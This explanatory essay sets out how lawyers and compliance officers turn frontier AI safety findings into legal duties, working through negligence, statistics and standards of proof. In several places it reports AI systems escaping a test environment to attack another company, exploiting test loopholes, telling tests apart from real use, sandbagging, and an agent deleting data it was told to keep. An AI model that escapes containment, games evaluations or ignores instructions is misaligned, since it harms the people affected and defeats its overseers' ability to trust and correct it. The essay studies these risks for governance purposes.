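# How lawyers and compliance officers translate frontier AI safety findings into corporate duties

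## From a safety test to a legal duty: the background

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The results of these tests are safety findings, as are any results of studies or incident reviews that bear on the harm a model could do. Engineers write these findings up as scores and caveats. It is then largely up to lawyers and compliance officers to work out whether the company must act on them, for example by fixing the model, holding back a release or telling a regulator. Carmakers and drug companies have employed people to do similar work for decades, but in AI both the work and the law behind it are new. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that American courts have only in the last few years begun to hear the first big batch of injury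 suits over general-purpose models.

### What safety work produces

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. For example, it might test whether the model can break into a computer network, or help someone get further with a biological weapon than they could alone. In red-teaming, people or automated systems test a model's safeguards by trying to get it to answer requests it should refuse. Researchers also study whether a model tends to misbehave when it has the choice, for example by deceiving users, cheating at tasks or doing worse on a test than it could, which is called sandbagging.

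Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed in August, along with a technical report and a separate investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

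Most outsiders learn about this work from two kinds of document. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests it ran and their results. A safety framework is a published policy stating which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what is supposed to happen at each threshold.

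Neither document normally lets a reader check the developer's safety claims. A developer might state, for example, that outside testers found the model's help with weapons was not "above threshold". Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues found in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that developers almost never publish the test protocol behind such a claim or explain why they chose that threshold. So the company's lawyers usually see far more than the public, at least until a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

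### Why the results are less settled than a crash test

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use to test, whereas a crash test has a fixed speed, a fixed barrier and a car that does not change from week to week. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that developers make these systems open-ended on purpose, so testers struggle to say exactly what to measure, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The older fields also have institutions that AI has only begun to develop: the Food and Drug Administration for medicines, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for cars, and databases that collect reports of harm after sale. One such database helped American health officials spot heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and adjust the dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17.

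Models have also become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Some faults also barely show up in testing. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as more reliable models on standard benchmarks.

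In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), a researcher at a security company, calculated how much evidence a clean test result provides. The example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known public benchmark, used by someone who thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output at some worrying rate or at half that rate. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a run with no harmful outputs is strong evidence: by Kaur's formula, it should lower the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result lowers the probability only to about 44%, and at 1 in 100,000 the probability hardly changes. The catastrophic harms that safety frameworks concentrate on may well be at the rare end of this range, though nobody has good measurements. The calculation assumes a fixed list of roughly independent prompts.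 A skilled attacker who nearly always succeeds against an unsafe model and seldom against a safe one can learn far more per attempt.

Early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to the modern demand for trials large enough to support their conclusions. Kaur places AI testing at the earlier stage, which seems fair. Computer scientists cannot yet give the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often must give. Bengio and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to assign liability when an AI system causes harm.

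### Four routes from a finding to a duty

A finding that uncertain can still bind a company through tort law, statute, directors' duties or contract.

Tort law is the body of rules on wrongful harm to people and property. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The injured person sues, usually for money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a successful plaintiff can recover compensatory damages, which cover the loss, and in exceptional cases also punitive damages. Tort reaches further than the other routes because it applies by default, without requiring a statute on frontier AI or prior dealings between the victim and the developer.

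Statutes can impose duties on a developer before anyone is harmed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. Each state's attorney general enforces its law through civil penalties, which don't directly compensate victims. A few statutes, including California's law on companion chatbots, let private individuals sue. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and the European Commission can fine developers that don't.

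Attorneys general can also act without waiting for an AI statute. On 14 October 2026, eight of them announced suits against OpenAI, mainly over product safety claims that they say were unfounded. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa added a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents. These are allegations, but they show how quickly a finding can lead to a lawsuit. The complaints came less than three months after OpenAI's first disclosure.

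Directors owe their duties to the company, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue them for breaching those duties. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and any damages the directors pay go to the company. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors' duties include the Caremark duty to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond in good faith to what is reported.

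A contract binds a developer to what it has promised a customer, a cloud provider or an insurer. Normally only the other party can enforce the promise, by claiming damages for its loss or, if the breach is serious enough, by ending the contract. Contract terms can be much more exact than the duties tort law imposes. For example, a bank that buys access to a model might require the developer to report any serious safety finding within ten days.

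These routes affect one another. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, and that they also take a failure to follow industry safety standards seriously. Compliance is weaker evidence of reasonable care, so a company that has obeyed every regulation can still lose a negligence case.

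### Negligence and its neighbours

On Ramakrishnan's reading of existing American law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues in 2024 shows how it works. Researchers ask a model to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose also that an internal test had found the hole a month earlier, and that the worm wrecked a small factory's machinery.

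The factory's owner has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is easy to prove here, since a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who were never its customers. Breach means that the developer's care fell below what was reasonable. One test for this, the Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The safety finding helps the owner prove breach, because the company knew of the hole and left it open. If nobody had run the test, the owner could still argue constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable firm would have found the hole. For causation, the owner must show that the worm would not have escaped but for the developer's carelessness, and that the link to the factory is direct enough for the developer to have foreseen this sort of harm. Damage is clear because machinery broke.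 If the factory had only lost a week's orders, the claim would be much weaker, since courts are less willing to compensate purely financial loss.

Ramakrishnan thinks this last limit will leave gaps. If a developer's carelessness lets a model working as a sales agent defraud a buyer, existing negligence law gives the buyer no claim against the developer. He wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover such cases.

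Products liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In the textbook version, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the seller was careless. The definition in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook, covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. In practice, the doctrine mixes strict rules with others that closely resemble negligence, and the mixture varies considerably from state to state.

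Whether products liability law covers AI models is still in dispute, and no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In the EU, the 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Even if American courts decide that AI models are products, products liability would probably not help the factory owner, because the developer had not sold anyone the model that wrote the worm.

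Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careful. Products liability is partly strict, but the purest form applies to activities that courts class as abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite, and would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. Courts are reluctant to add activities to this class. A safety finding that even careful work could not remove the risk would help to show that frontier AI development belongs in it. If courts did add it, proof of thorough testing would be no defence.

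### Who does the work, and in what order

Companies divide the work differently, but certain roles recur. The safety lead runs or commissions the tests and is usually the first to learn of bad results. The compliance officer tracks statutory requirements, the company's promises, and deadlines. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, decides what a finding means in law. Involving lawyers can also place some of the discussion under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of discovery. Serious findings go to a committee of the board.

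Outside evaluators include METR and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that OpenAI's recent documents name both government bodies as evaluators. A company will find it harder to withhold a finding that an outside evaluator also has.

Between them, these people take a finding through roughly the following steps:

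1. Read it: what the testers tried, on which version of the model, and how far the result reaches.
2. Decide whether it creates a duty to act.
3. Set the level of care, which comes down to which precautions are worth their cost.
4. Compare that with what other developers do and with what was technically possible at the time.
5. Check it against statutes and against the company's own published promises.
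6. Take it to the board if it is serious enough.
7. Carry it into contracts and insurance.
8. Record what the company decided and why, in words that a court may one day read.

In practice the steps overlap. A statutory deadline for reporting an incident can start to run before anyone is sure what the finding means, and a lawyer who first thinks about records at step eight is starting late. Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, in which case some findings would never reach step one.

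## Reading a safety finding for legal use

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer is about to release an agent model, which carries out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Testers give it 500 clean-up jobs and tell it each time to keep certain data. In 3 runs, the model deletes some of that data anyway. The testing team sends the company's lawyers a one-line summary reporting a failure rate of 0.6%.

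Before deciding what a safety finding means in law, a lawyer has to find out what the team measured, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were in place, what threshold it used, how uncertain the result is, and how closely the test resembles real use. It makes sense to check these in order, because the precision of the result doesn't matter if the team tested the wrong model.

### What the team tested

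The team may have counted only permanently lost data, or also data that a backup restored a minute later. The 500 runs may have been 500 different jobs, or 50 jobs repeated ten times each. If the team repeated jobs, all three deletions could come from one awkward job, and the 0.6% would be a poor guide to how often deletions will happen in customers' jobs.

Developers also test several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and readers can easily lose track of which result belongs to which snapshot. In a summary passage of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. Two pages later it explains that several of the biology scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers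 test such copies because refusals would hide what the model can do. In the system card for the previous model, Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not directly compared the helpful-only copy with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is probably right, but a lawyer who approves the sentence "the released model passed these tests" is approving a claim that the tests don't quite support.

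Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model, and Fable is the version whose biology and cybersecurity safeguards are strong enough for general release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*), then cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That change made any test result that relied on the original blocks out of date. In the invented case, the lawyer should ask whether the testers had switched on the permission checks that customers will have, because the finding is worse than it looks if the deletions happened with those checks on.

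### Which threshold, and what falls below it

Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists such work would otherwise need.

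Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passed the lower threshold, so it treated the threshold as crossed and applied the matching protections. It did the same for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Other developers have also acted on this kind of doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

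The decision on the higher threshold was closer. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Its strongest evidence against that conclusion came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, though, and protecting rice is quite different from building a weapon. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

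The most important sentence for a lawyer is probably Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can likely speed up expert teams developing novel bioweapons and materially increase their chances of success. A compliance record that says only "CB-2 not crossed, no action needed" would leave this out. Anthropic also restricted public access to the model's advanced biology abilities, even though its framework's threshold did not require it to. Harm can be foreseeable below a threshold, and although a court may consider safety frameworks as evidence of industry custom, it doesn't have to accept a threshold that the defendant set for itself.

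The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, records that the higher threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since the 2026 revision, the test has been whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but its finding about Mythos 5 and expert teams is arguably closer to the old wording than to the new. Anyone who records that a model is below a threshold should therefore also record which version of the framework they used.

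This threshold also has no number attached to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, agrees that the newest model had not crossed it but asks what score would have counted as crossing. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have meant the model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

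Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a developer about whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that dramatically speed up research, and one sign it looks for is AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. It decided that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, covered the models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate is too imprecise to establish whether the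 true figure is above or below 2.

### How uncertain the number is

The 0.6% in the invented case has the same problem, because three deletions in 500 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 1.74%. Over many repeated tests, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that the runs were independent and that the jobs were typical of those the company wants to draw conclusions about.

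The company can state as fact that the model deleted protected data in 3 of 500 test runs, and it can give 0.6% as its best estimate of the rate under these test conditions. It can't say that the model fails in under 1% of runs, because the upper end of the interval is well above 1%. It can't advertise the lower end of 0.12% either, but that bound shows that the data don't fit well with a claim that deletions happen only once in ten thousand runs.

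Real use multiplies the small gap between the two ends. The last column below assumes one customer gives the model 100 separate jobs.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 runs | Chance that the customer loses protected data at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 12 | 11% |
| 0.6% | 60 | 45% |
| 1.74% | 174 | 83% |

Suppose the engineers then change the model and run 300 fresh jobs with no deletions. This doesn't establish that they have fixed the fault, because a model that failed in 1% of runs would still complete 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). As with Kaur's 520 prompts, the clean result is evidence against failure rates above 1%, but only weak evidence against lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, so the team would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring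 that limit down to 0.1%.

The clean result is weak evidence that the change had any effect. If it had none and the true rate were still 0.6%, the engineers would see 300 clean runs about 16% of the time.

People make a similar mistake with experiments that find "no significant difference". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with hazardous kinds of laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

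Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. A company lawyer could easily summarise the trial as "AI gives novices no help with making a virus".

The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on this kind of task, but poor evidence that AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group finished that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The interval for the main result runs from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Some of the other results point towards modest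 help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for significance. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### From the test to real use, and to the next model

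Even a precise result may not apply outside the test. Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials, which would make success easier than for someone working in secret. The researchers also used models without the safety classifiers that block dangerous questions. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. A determined person might get much more help from the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

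Safety findings can also go out of date. Participants used models from the summer of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. A developer that cited the trial in December 2026 to support the release of a new model would be relying on evidence about products several generations old. In the invented case, the 3 in 500 result would likewise be evidence about an earlier setup once the developer retrained the model, changed its tools or let it run for ten hours instead of the ten minutes tested.

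Knowing why reviewers reached a finding helps readers judge how long it will last. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

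The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A lawyer who quotes "METR agrees that risk is low" should include those conditions, and above all the reason the risk is low. If a model is safe because it isn't yet capable of catastrophic harm, the finding holds only until the developer builds a more capable one, which frontier developers aim to do.

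Anthropic's own documents show how soon a new model can require a fresh judgment about risk. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In September Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities (the ability to act without detection) than earlier models, but judged that this did not raise the risk above the August assessment. That judgment may well be correct, but it concerned a new model, and METR's agreement in October about the July models can't substitute for a review of it.

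### Scientific significance and legal proof

In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally has to prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Many states require "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, and criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. None of these standards matches the scientist's usual cut-off of P below 0.05. A P value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, so a value of 0.05 does not mean that an effect is 95% likely.

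The virus trial's main result was far from statistically significant, but the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues gave an 85.5% probability that AI improves a novice's chances on a typical task. If a court accepted that analysis, the general claim that these models help novices would comfortably meet the civil standard of "more likely than not".

A plaintiff would also have to prove that AI made the difference in the particular case, and on this point the same numbers favour the developer. In lawsuits over toxic substances, some courts ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk, because only then is it more likely than not that a given victim's illness came from the exposure. If AI multiplies successes by 1.42, about 30% of the successes among people using it would not have happened without it, which is well short of half. At the top of the range, 2.62, the share would be about 62%.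 Courts disagree over how strictly to apply this reasoning, and it doesn't account for cases where AI made a success come sooner without being essential to it. A chat log in which the model corrected the mistake that was making someone's method fail would be much better evidence than an average.

The Supreme Court has refused to make statistical significance a legal requirement in at least one setting. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued a drug company that had not disclosed reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously let the case go ahead, noting that doctors and regulators also act on other kinds of evidence. The ruling concerned what investors need to know, so it doesn't settle what proves causation in an injury case. But it suggests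 that a compliance officer can't safely dismiss three deletions just because they are too few to be statistically significant.

A judge must approve an expert's testimony about any of these numbers before a jury hears it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under the leading decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether others can test the method, whether it has passed peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether experts in the field generally accept it. State rules vary, and New York courts still look mainly at general acceptance.

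The 500-run test should do fairly well under *Daubert*, provided the team kept its protocol and logs, because another expert could repeat it and its margin of error is easy to calculate. An opinion about the risk of a model escaping human control is much easier to challenge. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the published tests. A lawyer trying to exclude such an expert would quote statements like these.

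Judges can also exclude an expert opinion that goes too far beyond its data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician's experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of a chemical. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision that the gap between those studies and the electrician's lung cancer was too great. An expert who vouched for this year's model based on tests of last year's could face the same objection.

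Weak science hurts the plaintiff most, since the plaintiff has the burden of proof, but it also makes it harder for a developer to call an expert to testify that its model was safe. A plaintiff often has another source of evidence, because the hearsay rules generally let one side put the other's own statements before the jury. A developer's written view that its model can "materially increase" the chances of a weapons project could therefore be admitted without an expert to vouch for it, which is one reason to word findings carefully in internal memos.

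In the EU, national law sets the standard of proof, and it can be higher than the American one. In Germany, for example, the judge must be convinced that a fact is true. But the EU's new Product Liability Directive requires a court to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is at least likely. A safety finding too uncertain to meet the ordinary standard of proof might still be enough to trigger this presumption, which the developer could then try to rebut.

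## When a finding creates a duty to act

The lawyer in the invented case must next work out whether three deletions in 500 runs oblige the company to act. In a negligence suit, that depends first on whether the company owed the injured person a duty of care. A judge decides this as a question of law, often before discovery, so a developer that persuades the judge it owed no duty may never have to hand over its test results. If the case continues, a jury usually decides whether the company was careful enough.

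### Users, bystanders and victims of misuse

The duty extends to strangers who suffer physical harm, as with the factory hit by the escaped worm. If the agent model deletes allergy records at a clinic and a nurse then gives a patient a drug the patient is allergic to, the developer probably owed that patient reasonable care. The developer's duty remains even if the clinic shares the blame.

People whom a user deliberately attacks are in a weaker position. They can make two claims, which are easy to confuse. One is that the developer's product made the attack easier or more likely, and the other is that the developer learned of the danger and failed to warn anyone.

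The claim about the product concerns the developer's own conduct, so the ordinary duty can apply even though someone else did the harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had encouraged that kind of driving. By contrast, New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained handguns no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed their guns, partly because the makers were so remote from the shootings.

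A developer that runs its model on its own servers seems closer to the radio station, since it can detect and refuse dangerous requests. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, it gives up that control and looks more like the gun maker.

### Lost money and distress

Ramakrishnan's defrauded buyer has no claim against the developer of a dishonest sales agent because of an old rule limiting negligence claims for financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak had driven thousands of residents from their homes,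 but local businesses could not recover the income they lost when their customers left. Judges worry that financial losses from one careless act can spread from person to person with no obvious stopping point.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a parrot that escapes from a famous stock trader and starts talking plausibly about the markets. Someone who follows its tips and loses money has no claim against the trader, even if the loss was foreseeable.

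This limit matters for the deletion finding because American courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance cases, about whether lost data counts as property damage or only as a financial loss. A business customer will often have to rely on its contract instead. The lawyer should therefore ask where customers plan to use the agent. A deletion at a clinic could injure someone, which brings it clearly within the duty of care, while a deletion at an online shop would mostly cause financial loss.

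EU law is clearer on this point. The new Product Liability Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless people use the data for professional purposes. A family could therefore claim for financial losses if a defective agent destroyed its personal files, but the online shop could not use the directive to claim for its order book.

American negligence law also limits claims for emotional harm. Courts typically allow claims from people who were in physical danger or saw a close relative killed, and from a few others in special relationships. Ramakrishnan cites a New Jersey case in which vegetarians could not recover for their distress after a restaurant mistakenly served them meat. By the same reasoning, a child left severely distressed by a chatbot's sexual messages might have no negligence claim. The EU directive, by contrast, covers medically recognised damage to psychological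 health.

A suicide is a physical harm, so this limit doesn't block a bereaved family's claim, but it could be a greater obstacle for people who survive. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced suits against OpenAI on behalf of two people who allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. A court may have to decide whether psychosis counts as an illness like any other or as a form of distress.

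### Warning customers, and warning others about them

A company that discovers a danger after selling a product may have to warn the people who already have it. The Restatement (Third) sets four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people at risk, and can reasonably assume they don't know about it;
- it can get a warning to them that they can act on;
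- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

This is a products liability rule, so whether it applies to AI is still disputed. A developer that sells access through the cloud would usually meet the second and third conditions easily, because it has an account for every customer.

Warning outsiders about a customer is different, because American law doesn't normally require anyone to control another adult or protect that person's potential victims. The main exception is for special relationships, and the leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could easily have identified. The therapist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should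 recognise, such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the victim.

The same court limited this duty four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day of his release. The court found no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened anyone identifiable.

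A chatbot company has far more people to watch than a therapist does. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide each week. A duty to report every worrying conversation would produce a huge number of false alarms and expose many people's private troubles to the police. These problems are better reasons to limit the duty, perhaps to cases where trained staff have read the messages and found a credible threat, than to reject it entirely.

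### What the company knew, and what it should have known

Most of these duties depend on foreseeability. In some states, the judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Others leave it mainly to the jury, which considers it when deciding whether the duty was breached. The reasoning is similar in both. A harm can be foreseeable without being likely. The agent is unlikely to delete protected data in any particular job, but after three deletions, the company can foresee that it will happen again.

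The lawyer can start with the kind of harm, because the company needs to have predicted only the general sort of accident, not the exact chain of events. Three deletions make further data loss foreseeable, along with injuries to people who depend on the data, but they are little help in predicting whether the agent might send a customer's money to a stranger.

Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as the company's actual knowledge. The company therefore knew of the deletions once its testers did, even if the general counsel never opened the summary. The law is less clear when one team knows about the deletions and another knows that clinics are about to buy the agent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts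 have been more reluctant to allow this. A compliance officer would be wise to assume that a plaintiff will argue for combining employees' knowledge.

The older Restatement (Second) distinguishes two kinds of constructive knowledge. A company has "reason to know" a fact if a sensible person would infer it from the information the company already holds. It "should know" a fact if reasonable care would have required it to find out. After the 500 runs, the company has reason to know that the agent sometimes ignores instructions to keep data.

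How specific the knowledge is matters too. Any developer knows that agents sometimes take destructive actions, which is a reason to test them and to recommend backups. This developer also knows that, during clean-up jobs, a particular model has deleted data it was told to keep. If the engineers found that this happened only with shared folders, the company could block deletions there. Specific knowledge usually makes a precaution less burdensome, because the company can target the fault, and that makes doing nothing harder to defend.

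### From a duty to test to a duty to act

A developer can't avoid liability just by not looking for risks. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case brought by an insulation worker with asbestosis, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to test their products. Risks that no reasonable test could have revealed fall under the state-of-the-art defence.

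The plaintiff must also show that reasonable testing would have made a difference. Suppose the developer ran no tests and the agent's true failure rate is 0.6%. A test of 50 independent runs would have had about a 74% chance of showing no deletions (0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.74), so the missing test probably wouldn't have prevented anything. A test would need 116 runs to be more likely than not to show at least one deletion, and with 500 runs the chance is about 95%. The two sides' experts would therefore argue about whether a reasonable developer would have run a test and how many runs it would have included.

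Once a company has a result, it has to respond reasonably. No rule sets the failure rate at which it must investigate. The company should look further into a weak result when a plausible explanation for it would change what the company does and can be checked at reasonable cost. The worse the potential harm, the less evidence is needed to justify investigating. One odd answer about a pathogen could justify weeks of work, while one badly formatted spreadsheet could wait.

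The three deletions easily meet this test. An engineer can read the three logs in an afternoon. If the scoring software miscounted, the company can correct the record and stop there. If all three deletions came from one awkward job, the team should run that job a few hundred more times. If the agent repeated the instruction to keep the data and then deleted it, the team would need to look for the same behaviour in other kinds of work.

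More testing isn't always enough, because a company that releases the agent while it investigates exposes customers to a risk it already has reason to know about. The company could delay the release, or make the agent ask permission before each deletion until the engineers finish. Whether reasonable care requires the delay or the permission step depends on how burdensome each is and how large the risk is.

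### What courts have decided so far

The most important American ruling on a chatbot company's duty of care is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a trial court issued at an early stage of the case. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google for negligence, among other claims.

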